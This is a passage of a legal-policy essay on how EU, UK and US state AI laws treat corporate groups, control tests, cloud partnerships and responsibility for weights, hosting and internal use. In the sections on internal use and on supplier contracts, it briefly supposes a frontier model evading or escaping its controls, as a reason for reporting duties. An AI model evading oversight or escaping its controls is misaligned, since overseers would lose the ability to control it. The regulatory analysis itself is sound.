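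The 2026 amendments can support either side. The new supervision rule refers to several providers within one undertaking, which suggests that the Act uses "undertaking" in the wide competition-law sense, but also that a provider is something smaller. Article 101 mentions only providers. The European Parliament had wanted "group of undertakings" in the supervision rule, so perhaps not everyone thought "undertaking" clearly covered a whole group.

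The law firm Freshfields takes the wider view in *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, which describes fines under the Act as based on group turnover. The Act's requirement that fines be dissuasive supports this view, because €15 million would not deter a group that earns that much in less than half an hour. It would also be odd if the cap rose with the group's turnover for a faulty hiring tool but not for a model that could help someone build a weapon. But the Act's wording fits the narrower reading slightly better. The Commission will probably try the wider one, and the Court of Justice will have to settle the question if a provider objects.

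Even if the cap on fines is based on the whole group, the Commission may not be able to make the rest of the group pay. Competition law lets the Commission fine the parent and the subsidiary jointly, but Article 101 provides only for fines on providers, and a poor subsidiary might be unable to pay. *ILVA* doesn't solve this problem, because it concerned the size of the fine and not who has to pay it.

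Small independent developers have a different complaint, about fines. For breaches of the ordinary duties on AI systems, the maximum fine for SMEs and small mid-caps is the *lower* of the percentage and the fixed amount. For a firm with a turnover of €100 million, that is €3 million instead of €15 million. Article 101 has no such rule, so the same firm could face a fine of €15 million for a breach concerning a model. This gives small model developers less protection from fines than small makers of hiring software, which makes sense if models are the more dangerous product.

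### A law written for groups

The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law from 2022, avoids the argument about turnover by defining an undertaking to include all the companies in a group that one company controls. It applies to "gatekeepers", meaning undertakings with an important platform and either yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. The platform must normally have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A group can't escape the law by dividing a service among several companies, and it can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

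Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft were the first six companies named as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, in 2023. No independent AI developer was on the list. But most of a gatekeeper's duties are meant to keep competition fair and apply only to the platforms the Commission names, such as Google Search. They don't oblige Google to test Gemini for dangerous abilities. For AI safety, the Act is useful mainly as a model for drafting, because it defines an undertaking to include the whole corporate group. A similar definition in the AI Act would have settled whose turnover counts when fines are calculated.

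### Who signed the Code of Practice?

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help providers show that they comply with the Act. Published in July 2025, it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary and doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, but a company that refuses must show the Commission another way of meeting the same duties.

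The signatories of the Code of Practice include independent developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral) and large technology groups (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM). Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code was legally uncertain and went beyond the Act (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). xAI, which was still independent at the time, signed only the safety chapter. Ownership therefore explains very little about which developers signed, and Meta's objection had nothing to do with being part of a group.

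The Code could have changed what happened after the breaches in Irregular's tests. Signatories must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. This duty applies even if nobody is killed or injured, whereas the American state laws on stolen weights require a death or injury. If the breaches were serious enough to count, Google and Anthropic had the same deadline for telling the regulator, whatever they chose to tell the public.

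### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that represents model providers, so he may well have seen the letters. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

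The Commission at first named none of the recipients. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified two, OpenAI and Anthropic, both independent. This is weak evidence that the Commission is harder on independent developers, because both had already disclosed incidents when the first requests went out and Google had not. The Commission may also have written to Google without saying so. But if regulators mostly follow up what is already in the news, a developer that discloses an incident early will be questioned sooner than one that waits.

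On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall may treat developers more equally than a fine, because it removes the model from the market whoever owns the developer. It would still hurt Anthropic more than Alphabet, which could rely on advertising revenue while Gemini was unavailable.

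Large groups also attract regulators' attention through their other businesses. On 2 December, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The same day, the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). It asked, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, what they were doing about other companies' apps that make such images. Google and Meta received these questions because they run platforms where people find apps, not because they train AI models.

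## When should two companies be counted as one?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning those linked to it by control, but neither act defines control. Neither the California definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack nor the RAISE text from the New York State Senate gives a percentage of shares or a list of factors for deciding when one company controls another.

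This makes no difference for Google DeepMind, because Alphabet owns all of Google. But a large cloud company owns 27% of Firm C, the invented developer with $400 million in revenue, and Firm C has the heavier duties only if that stake amounts to control.

A court would probably borrow a definition of control from elsewhere. Both acts define "affiliate" in nearly the same words as the federal securities rules, which define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, contract or other means. Under that definition, a cloud company whose contract let it decide which models a laboratory released might control the laboratory without owning any shares. But a judge would still have to decide how much power amounts to control.

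New York may get an answer sooner, because the RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. That department already supervises insurance companies under a law that presumes anyone with at least 10% of a company's votes controls it. If the office used the same threshold, Firm C's owner would probably count as an affiliate in New York, whatever California's courts decided.

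### Four ways to test for control

The simplest test is majority ownership, which says a company controls another if it has more than half of the votes. Anyone with a list of shareholders can apply it, but it misses cases where a company has control without a majority. An investor with 49% will win most votes in practice, because many small shareholders don't take part. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director of OpenAI Group without owning most of its shares.

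American banking law has a broader test. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares.
- It controls the election of a majority of the directors.
- The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, finds that it has a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies.

For a long time investors had to guess what the Federal Reserve would regard as a controlling influence over a company. In 2020 it published graded presumptions. The more votes an investor has in a company, the fewer other ties the two can have before the Federal Reserve presumes control. The table shows how this works for business dealings between them.

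| Investor's share of the votes | The Federal Reserve presumes control if dealings with the investor make up at least |
|---|---|
| 5% to just under 10% | 10% of the company's yearly revenue or expenses |
| 10% to just under 15% | 5% |
| 15% to just under 25% | 2% |

Similar scales apply to board seats and shared executives. The Federal Reserve also presumes control if an investor holds a third or more of a company's total equity, even if the shares carry no votes. In each case the investor can try to prove otherwise.

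Under European Union merger law, one company controls another if it can exercise "decisive influence" over it. A minority shareholder can have this influence if it can block the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers. According to the European Commission's guidance, a long-term supply contract can also contribute to control in exceptional cases, if the supplier has other ties to the company, such as shares. This test suits AI laboratories fairly well, since an investor that can block the budget can also limit what the laboratory spends on safety.

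UK merger law has three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine the company's policy without such a majority. The lowest is material influence, where the investor can't dictate policy but can affect it significantly. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company any of these levels of control over another, or that moves it from a lower level to a higher one.

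A small stake can be enough for material influence if the investor has other ties to the company. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* gives two examples. In 2006 the regulator asserted jurisdiction over a 15% stake in a dairy company, partly because the investor had a seat on the board. In 2019 it did the same over Amazon's 16% stake in Deliveroo, a food-delivery company. Amazon also had a board seat and supplied Deliveroo's cloud computing.

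### What the partnership contracts contained

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about three AI partnerships. A year later, the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) described those partnerships. The table gives the sums that the companies or the press had already made public.

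| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Cloud services the developer agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, leaving out any commitment linked to the last $4 billion of investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore returned to the investor as payment for computing. One of the cloud companies wrote in an internal document that this limited its risk, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the developer couldn't pay.

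The contracts also gave the cloud companies some say in the developers' business. At least one let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

For safety, the most interesting term effectively barred at least one developer from releasing a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. Developers sometimes give a new model to a small group of customers first to find problems. This term could have made that harder, although the FTC's staff considered it only as a matter of competition.

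The cloud companies learned a lot about the developers too. One saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers, and one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, claimed in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared overnight, Microsoft would have the rights, people, computing and data to continue the work alone.

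The staff removed confidential details, so it is often impossible to tell which partnership had which term. They also didn't consider whether the terms amounted to control. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), which fellow FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, supported publishing the facts but dismissed the report's section on the partnerships' possible effects as speculation from a short study of three deals. That objection doesn't affect the report's account of the contract terms.

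### What the UK regulator decided

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. It began looking at the two companies in December 2023, after Microsoft had backed Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) examines three sources of power, starting with investment. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but it had no right to appoint directors and few veto rights beyond the usual investor protections. It had less than an hour's notice before Altman's dismissal was announced. Its offer to hire OpenAI's staff pressured the board to take him back, but so did the staff's threat to resign. The CMA concluded that Microsoft influenced these events but did not drive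 them.

Supplying OpenAI's computing gave Microsoft more power over OpenAI. Microsoft had been the only supplier for years, which limited where OpenAI could sell its models. In January 2025 the companies agreed that Microsoft would have the first chance to supply new capacity, and that OpenAI could buy whatever Microsoft didn't supply from other companies. Microsoft remained the only computing supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models.

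The third source was intellectual property. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and the CMA found evidence that it influenced OpenAI's commercial plans. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems not to have objected.

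The CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI, but that Microsoft couldn't determine OpenAI's policy because OpenAI had found other investors, suppliers and partners. The CMA gave particular weight to computing terms that were six weeks old, so it might have reached a different conclusion if it had decided in 2024.

Foxglove, a British campaign group, blamed the clearance on technology companies persuading the prime minister to weaken the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The CMA's written reasons are detailed enough to explain the decision on their own, but the government was certainly pressing regulators to favour growth at the time.

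Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA still couldn't review the partnership, because merger law concerns changes in control and the deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had long passed. A safety law that borrowed the UK test would have to leave out the change-in-control requirement and the deadline, because a safety regulator needs to know who has power over a laboratory now, whenever they acquired it.

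The other three partnerships gave the CMA less trouble:

- **Google and Anthropic.** The CMA found no material influence, as CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* records. Google had non-voting shares, loans that it could convert into shares, and a right to be consulted, according to Tech Monitor. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA concentrated on the fact that Anthropic could buy computing and sell its models elsewhere. Anthropic's UK turnover was also below the £70 million threshold for a review (Verdict).
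- **Amazon and Anthropic.** The CMA closed this case in September 2024 because the companies' share of the UK market was too small. Hervé, in *CMA clears Amazon’s partnership with Anthropic after phase 1 review*, writes that the companies "passed" the market-share test, but he must mean the opposite, since passing it would have allowed a review. (He advised Amazon on the case.)
- **Microsoft and Mistral.** Microsoft stood to own less than 1% of Mistral, with no board seat or special rights. The CMA found no material influence.

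Exclusivity seems to have mattered more than the amount invested. Google had put over $2 billion into Anthropic, but Anthropic could take its business to Amazon.

### Microsoft and OpenAI under each test

The partnership has changed a great deal since the CMA's decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of the new company. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By September 2026, Microsoft's stake was 24%, and OpenAI was bringing Microsoft $10 billion a quarter.

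The table shows how the tests apply to this partnership and to Firm C, assuming that the 27% stake in Firm C carries voting rights but no other rights.

| Test | Does Microsoft control OpenAI? | Does the cloud company control Firm C? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the votes | No | No |
| US banking law: 25% of the votes | No, by one percentage point | Yes |
| US banking law: majority of the board | No, the Foundation appoints it | No |
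| US banking law: graded presumptions | Presumed yes, if Microsoft's shares count as voting shares | Already yes at 25% |
| EU: decisive influence | Probably not | Only if 27% is usually enough to win shareholder votes |
| UK: de facto control | Probably not | Probably not |
| UK: material influence | Probably yes | Probably yes |

Under the graded presumptions, the Federal Reserve would presume that Microsoft controls OpenAI if Microsoft had 24% of the votes and their dealings made up at least 2% of OpenAI's expenses. Dealings of $10 billion in a quarter would be less than 2% only if OpenAI spent more than $500 billion in that quarter, which it plainly doesn't. But only the Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so Microsoft's shares may not count as voting shares. In that case the presumption wouldn't apply, and Microsoft's 24% stake is also below the one-third limit for total equity.

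Fortune (2024) reported that EU regulators saw no need to formally investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because it fell short of a takeover under the EU test. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, confirmed in June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft since then, so the Commission would probably reach the same conclusion today.

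The tests also give odd results over time. If Microsoft's shares count as voting shares, it controlled OpenAI under the 25% rule in October 2025 but no longer did by September 2026. The drop of three percentage points in its stake probably changed little in practice.

The choice of test matters more for Firm C than for OpenAI, because OpenAI's own revenue already puts it in the higher tier under the state laws.

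A low threshold such as material influence would cover Firm C, but it would also cover many other companies. If a 16% stake with a board seat were enough, a start-up that sold such a stake to Amazon would have Amazon's revenue added to its own, even though Amazon wouldn't have to help pay for compliance. Anthropic could count as an affiliate of both Amazon and Google, which compete with each other. Small laboratories might then avoid the investors best able to supply them with computing power.

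Something like the banking test is probably the best way to decide whose revenue counts. The 25% rule and the board rule are easy to apply, and the power to find a controlling influence covers the cases they miss. But the graded presumptions for business dealings have a serious gap, because they apply only to companies with at least 5% of the *votes*. Cloud companies' sales of Claude made up 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft made all of those sales, at least one of them accounted for more than 14% of Anthropic's revenue. That would be enough for a presumption of control if that company held 5% of the votes, but Amazon's and Google's shares carry none. A state that copied the test could close the gap by also counting non-voting shares, as the EU does when it decides whether a firm is small.

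### Splitting a developer in two

A control test also helps stop companies from avoiding a law by splitting up. Suppose a law covers any entity that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, as in the sample wording from Ball and Ramakrishnan. A parent company that spends $1.2 billion moves the work into two new subsidiaries, each of which spends $600 million of its own money. If the law counts each company separately, neither subsidiary is covered, although the same people are doing the same research. If it counts affiliates together, the total is $1.2 billion and both are covered.

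Less obviously, the parent might have an outside firm do half of the research. If the parent pays the firm $600 million for that work, it has still spent $1.2 billion, and the law covers the parent. The arrangement works better if another investor funds the outside firm directly. The parent's spending then falls to $600 million, and whether the two companies count as one depends on who controls the outside firm.

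Ball and Ramakrishnan would use four existing legal remedies to counter such tricks. The cases they cite suggest that some would work much better than others.

**Veil piercing** usually requires a company's owner to have used the company to commit fraud or treated its money as their own. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a case from New York's highest court, Carlton had divided a taxi fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs sued him personally. The court ruled that dividing the business this way was not enough to make Carlton pay, although it left open a claim against the taxi companies as a single business. The case is close to the AI example, and it isn't encouraging for a regulator. Veil piercing also decides who pays a debt, so it is of little use for deciding who must write a safety framework.

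**Substantive consolidation** lets a bankruptcy court combine the assets and debts of related companies. In *Owens Corning* (2005), the case that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, a federal appeals court refused to consolidate a building-materials group. It held that companies can be combined only if their creditors treated them as one before the bankruptcy, or if their finances are so entangled that separating them would hurt every creditor. Two solvent subsidiaries with well-kept accounts would not be consolidated under this test.

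**The integrated enterprise test** comes from labour law and is based on whether companies share operations, management, control of labour relations, and ownership. In *Radio and Television Broadcast Technicians v. Broadcast Service of Mobile* (1965), the Supreme Court treated several radio stations with a common owner as one employer, which made their combined revenue high enough for the federal labour board to take the case. The two research subsidiaries would very likely count as one company under this test if they shared computers, managers, and an owner.

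The common control tests in the Bank Holding Company Act are the easiest to apply here, because the parent owns both subsidiaries outright. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to avoid the law.

The last two suit a spending threshold better because they depend on how the companies are connected, regardless of why they were split. The legislature should still write one into the statute.

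### Companies that act together

Counting affiliates together doesn't help if the two companies have no common owner. Suppose two unrelated laboratories train one model together, and each contributes 6 × 10^25 operations. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which puts the model above the threshold in both states. But California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, an amount of computing above the threshold to train the model. Each laboratory has used less than that, so each could argue that it isn't a frontier developer.

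New York's act defines "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert", so the two laboratories could together be one frontier developer. Several investors could also together be a single controller of both laboratories. If three cloud companies with 20% of the votes each agreed to vote together, the group would be a person with 60%.

The act doesn't specify which member of a group has to publish the safety framework or pay the fine. It also doesn't define "in concert", and almost every frontier developer works closely with a supplier. Microsoft, for example, designed and built supercomputers with OpenAI specifically to train OpenAI's models. A court would probably require a shared plan to develop the model, in which case an ordinary cloud contract wouldn't make the supplier part of the developer. The new office could settle both points in its rules.

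### Would anyone notice?

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other answer is that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. This is probably true of the crudest kind, where a company suddenly splits in two. A company that spends $1.2 billion a year on AI needs data centres and well-known researchers, so journalists would notice the split.

Officials can know that two companies are close without knowing what their contracts contain. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was public, but the FTC still needed legal orders to learn the terms. The CMA found that it needed to check the companies' first account of Microsoft's consent rights against their internal documents, and it took almost 15 months to decide whether Microsoft had control. Officials enforcing an annual safety duty can't take that long to decide who controls whom.

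Visibility also doesn't help if the arrangement is legal. In March 2024 Microsoft hired many of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, and acquired some of its assets without buying the company. The CMA decided that the team and its know-how counted as an "enterprise", so it could review the deal, which it then cleared. The state AI laws have no equivalent rule and define a frontier developer by who trained the model. If a group hired a laboratory's whole staff in this way and licensed its existing model, the nearly empty company left behind would remain the model's developer. The group would become a frontier developer only when it began to train a frontier model itself.

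The claim is also weaker for companies near the threshold. A laboratory that spends $1.2 billion is much less conspicuous than Google, and a private company doesn't have to publish its research budget. A law could deal with this by requiring companies to report their spending once it reaches, say, half the threshold.

### Should dependence be enough?

Under even a good control test, Anthropic would count as independent of Amazon and Google. Some people may find this unsatisfactory because Anthropic relies so much on both companies. The law could instead give duties to any company that a developer depends on heavily, such as one that supplies more than half of the developer's computing.

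There is a reasonable argument for counting two companies as one even when neither controls the other. A supplier can put pressure on a laboratory without holding any votes in it. The CMA found that Microsoft could do this through its control of computing, and a laboratory that is short of chips may not want to annoy its supplier by delaying a popular model. If duties depend only on control, large groups also have a reason to exert their influence through contracts and non-voting shares. The laboratory would then face much the same commercial pressure, but only the laboratory would be responsible for the result.

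The main difficulty is that a supplier without control can't make the laboratory comply. If Amazon had to answer for how Anthropic tests its models, it would want the right to supervise the tests, and perhaps to approve each release. A rule meant to deal with Amazon's influence over Anthropic would therefore increase it. Or Amazon might decide that the risk wasn't worth taking and keep its chips for its own models.

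Dependence is also hard to measure. A laboratory that gets 60% of its computing from one company may be able to switch within months, while another that gets 30% from a supplier may have built all its software around that supplier's chips. The percentages change quickly, as they did at OpenAI. Two companies can also depend on each other, as Microsoft and OpenAI do.

Dependence is therefore a poor reason to treat two companies as one, or to make a supplier responsible for testing another company's models, but it is a better reason to require disclosure. A regulator could require a frontier developer to report who supplies its computing, who can veto its decisions or must be told of them in advance, and whether any contract restricts when it can release a model. New York's office could probably ask for this in the ownership statement that large developers have to file. Developers already have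 the information, so reporting it would take little work.

A legislature could go a little further and make some contract terms unenforceable. A cloud company should not be able to penalise a laboratory for delaying a model because it failed a safety test, whether or not the company owns shares in the laboratory. This rule would address the pressure on laboratories directly, without anyone having to decide who controls whom.

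## Who is responsible when computing, weights or distribution sit with another company?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois make the developer responsible for almost everything, even when another company owns the computers, stores the weights or deals with the customers. A cloud company that has never trained a frontier model has no duties under these laws, even if it stores copies of one. But the New York State Senate's text leaves a large developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for any harm, and that could include a supplier with no duty under the act to prevent it.

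### Five functions, two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories train equally capable models, and both have enough revenue for the heavier duties. One belongs to a technology group that also owns a cloud company and an office software company. The other is independent, but rents computers from the same cloud company and licenses its model to the same software company.

During training, the cloud company knows how many chips each laboratory is using and for how long, because it needs these figures for billing. It can also stop either training run by switching off the machines. But only the laboratories have a legal duty at this stage, which is to work out whether they will pass 10^26 operations. The independent can check its count against its invoices, while the subsidiary, which may never receive an invoice, can ask its sister company for the logs. The subsidiary has less say over how many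 chips it gets, because its parent decides, while the independent has a contract for a certain number.

Both sets of weights then sit in the cloud company's data centre. The cloud company guards the building and maintains the machines, and each laboratory decides which of its own staff can open the files. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, treat security as a shared responsibility because a laboratory that is careless with passwords can lose its weights even from a very secure building. The state laws make the laboratory responsible for all of it. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". The section sets no minimum level of protection and doesn't mention data-centre owners.

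If a thief used the weights to injure someone, the developer would have to report it. In New York, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the *developer* concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to believe so. An independent developer's period doesn't begin just because the cloud company's guards know of the incident. A subsidiary's may not either, because the guards work for a different company. At Meta, the AI teams and the security staff have the same employer, so a court would be more likely to treat the guards' knowledge as the developer's.

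The laboratory knows most about safety testing. The cloud company can see that its machines are busy, but it can't tell which test is running without looking at the customer's code and data, which its terms of service normally forbid. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. A subsidiary may leave some of the testing to its group's central security team, but it still has to publish the summary. Independent laboratories and subsidiaries can both hold back a model that fails testing, but a subsidiary's parent can overrule it.

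Hosting means running the finished model for customers. If the independent hosts its own model on rented machines, it sees the customers' requests and can block anyone who misuses the model. If the cloud company sells access directly, it may be the only one to see the requests. It would then be the first able to notice and stop a customer trying to make a weapon. But a frontier developer must report only incidents that concern "its" frontier models. Even if Amazon's Nova models made Amazon a frontier developer, it probably wouldn't have to report an incident with Claude, which it only hosts. It could still report one voluntarily, because all three states accept reports from the public.

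The software company decides whether the model can read a user's email or make payments, and how many people get it on the first day. It has no duties under the state laws, although in the EU it would have some as the provider of an AI system. Customising the model probably wouldn't make the company a frontier developer, because the company itself wouldn't have used 10^26 operations. The laboratory has to publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. The independent laboratory can write those restrictions into its licence and stop supplying a company that ignores them. The subsidiary can't realistically sue its sister company, or cut it off without the parent's consent.

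The subsidiary can therefore get information from the other companies more easily than the independent laboratory can, but it has more difficulty refusing their requests. A law that gives both laboratories the same duties would have to address the independent's lack of information and the subsidiary's lack of power to refuse.

### Is a sister company a "third party"?

A developer's report on a new model is due when the developer "deploys" it. All three state laws define this as making the model available to a "third party" for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. None of them defines "third party", which the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) confirms for California. If Google let Waymo, a driverless-car company that Alphabet also owns, use an unreleased Gemini model, it isn't clear whether Google would have deployed it.

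There are two good arguments that it would. The law normally treats two companies as separate persons even if they have the same owner. The drafters also included the rest of a group when they counted revenue "together with its affiliates", but left those words out of the definition of "deploy", which suggests the omission was deliberate.

On the other hand, businesses often use "third party" to mean someone outside the group. The laws deal separately with internal use, and most people would probably call Waymo's use of Gemini internal to Alphabet. It would also be odd if the answer depended on how a group arranges its companies. When Meta's AI teams give a model to colleagues who work on Facebook, they aren't deploying it, because everyone involved works for Meta. If Meta moved the teams into a subsidiary, the same step would require a public report.

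The Illinois General Assembly's text slightly favours treating Waymo as a third party. It calls the yearly auditor a "third party" but also bans financial ties between auditor and developer, and part of this ban would be unnecessary if "third party" already excluded affiliates. However, the ban also covers outside firms that merely own some shares, so it would have a purpose on either reading.

The table shows when each reading would require a release report.

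| Who gets the new model | If a sister company is a third party | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own staff | No report | No report |
| A sister company's engineers, mainly to test it | No report | No report |
| A sister company's 50,000 staff, for their daily work | Report | No report |
| A sister company, to sell to the public | Report | Report, if the sale counts as the laboratory's own |
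| An unrelated investor's 50,000 staff, for their daily work | Report | Report |

None of the three laws requires a report for the engineers who test the model, because all three exempt access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Illinois also exempts access primarily for research. A group might stretch this exemption by asking all 50,000 staff for feedback and calling their daily work an evaluation.

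The condition in the fourth row matters because a court that read the text very literally could find that nobody had to report a public release. The laboratory would have given the model only to its sister company, which wouldn't count as a third party, and the sister company wouldn't be a frontier developer because it hadn't trained the model. I doubt any court would accept this reading, but the legislatures could have ruled it out in a few words.

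Treating affiliates as third parties makes the rules stricter about releases but more lenient about testing. A large developer's report must state how far "third-party evaluators" were involved. If Waymo is a third party, Google could count tests by Waymo's engineers as outside evaluation. A good definition would treat affiliates as third parties when they receive a model for their own use, but not when they check its safety.

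### Who answers for internal use elsewhere in the group?

A large developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from "internal use of its frontier models". The phrase could cover use by the developer alone or by anyone in its group.

A group could argue both that Waymo isn't a third party, so Google doesn't have to publish a report, and that Waymo's use isn't internal to Google, so Google doesn't have to send the state a summary. Each argument is defensible on its own, but if both succeeded, thousands of people could use a very capable model without any report to the public or the state. An independent laboratory couldn't make both arguments, because anyone outside the laboratory is plainly a third party.

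Even if the duty covers Waymo's use, it binds only Google. Waymo doesn't have to keep records for Google or answer its questions, so Google might have to ask Alphabet to make Waymo cooperate. Similarly, California's anonymous channel for staff complaints isn't clearly open to a Waymo engineer who sees the model evading its controls.

ARI's proposed federal law would avoid both problems. It treats internal use as a form of deployment and applies its safety standards to covered models "regardless of who is using them or where they are being used". Developers would have to publish test results only for models they release to the public. That seems right, since a regulator needs to know about an unreleased model at Waymo but the public may not need to.

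New York's office could fix this without a new statute by adopting a rule such as "Use by an affiliate is internal use by the developer. A developer deploys a model when it or an affiliate makes the model available to anyone outside the group." The developer would then have to send the state a summary that covered Waymo, and publish a report when Waymo's customers got the model.

### How banks deal with suppliers

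Banks also rely on other companies, sometimes in the same group, for important work. A bank might keep its customers' accounts on Amazon's computers or a sister company's. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, published guidelines on such arrangements in 2019. Under these, a bank remains fully responsible for any function it outsources and must keep enough staff and expertise to supervise the supplier, so that it doesn't become an "empty shell".

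The guidelines apply to suppliers both inside and outside a bank's group. A bank that uses a sister company still needs a written contract, and for important functions it also needs an exit plan and the right to inspect the supplier. It should have objective reasons for choosing the sister company, agree the same terms that unrelated companies would, and deal with any conflict of interest. The guidelines make some allowance for groups, such as letting their banks share a central exit plan.

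The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has governed banks' technology suppliers since January 2025, keeps most of this approach. A bank is still responsible for what a sister company does with its data, and the contract rules still apply.

But DORA adds direct European oversight of the suppliers that matter most to the financial system, which the guidelines lacked. In November 2025 the authorities named 19 of these critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. DORA exempts suppliers that belong to a financial group and work mainly for it. The exemption makes sense for banks because a failure at Amazon could stop hundreds of them at once, whereas a failure at one group's computing subsidiary mostly affects that group, which bank supervisors already watch.

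Legislators should be cautious about copying the exemption into an AI law. No safety regulator supervises Alphabet or Meta as a whole, so an exempt supplier might have no supervision at all. The danger also differs, because a thief who copies the weights of one frontier model can harm people who have never dealt with the developer, even if the data centre served only one group. The exemption would probably cover a company that runs data centres only for Meta but not Google's cloud business, which has many outside customers. Having outside customers would be a strange basis for deciding whose security the state should inspect.

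### A similar rule for AI

An AI version of the outsourcing rules might read as follows:

1. A frontier developer remains responsible for its duties under this act when another company, including an affiliate, does part of the work.
2. It must have a written contract with any company that trains, stores, tests or hosts its frontier models. The contract must state who can reach the weights and who can shut the model down.
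3. The contract must let the developer, its auditor and the state inspect the records and premises that concern the model.
4. The supplier must tell the developer within 24 hours if it has reason to suspect that someone has copied the weights or that the model has escaped its controls.
5. The developer must keep a plan for leaving the supplier, which covers moving the weights, deleting the supplier's copies and shutting the model down safely.
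6. If the developer and the supplier are parts of the same company, a written policy with a named senior officer replaces the contract.

Requiring suppliers to notify developers of suspected incidents would probably do the most good. If a supplier had 24 hours to tell the developer, and the developer then had 72 hours to tell the state, the state would hear within four days of the supplier's first suspicion, whoever owned the supplier. The laws would also have to count the theft of weights as an incident even when nobody is hurt.

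Audit access would also fill a gap in the Illinois law, which entitles the auditor to all the materials it reasonably needs but does not clearly require a cloud company to hand over its own. The cloud company would object that an auditor might see other customers' data. A contract could give the cloud company the same protections against copying that Illinois gives developers.

The exit plan is harder to carry over from banking to AI. A bank must keep serving its customers if a supplier fails, but an AI developer can hardly find tens of thousands of spare chips within a week. For most frontier models, it would be enough if the developer could stop the model safely and recover its weights. The developer would need to do more if hospitals or power companies depended on the model.

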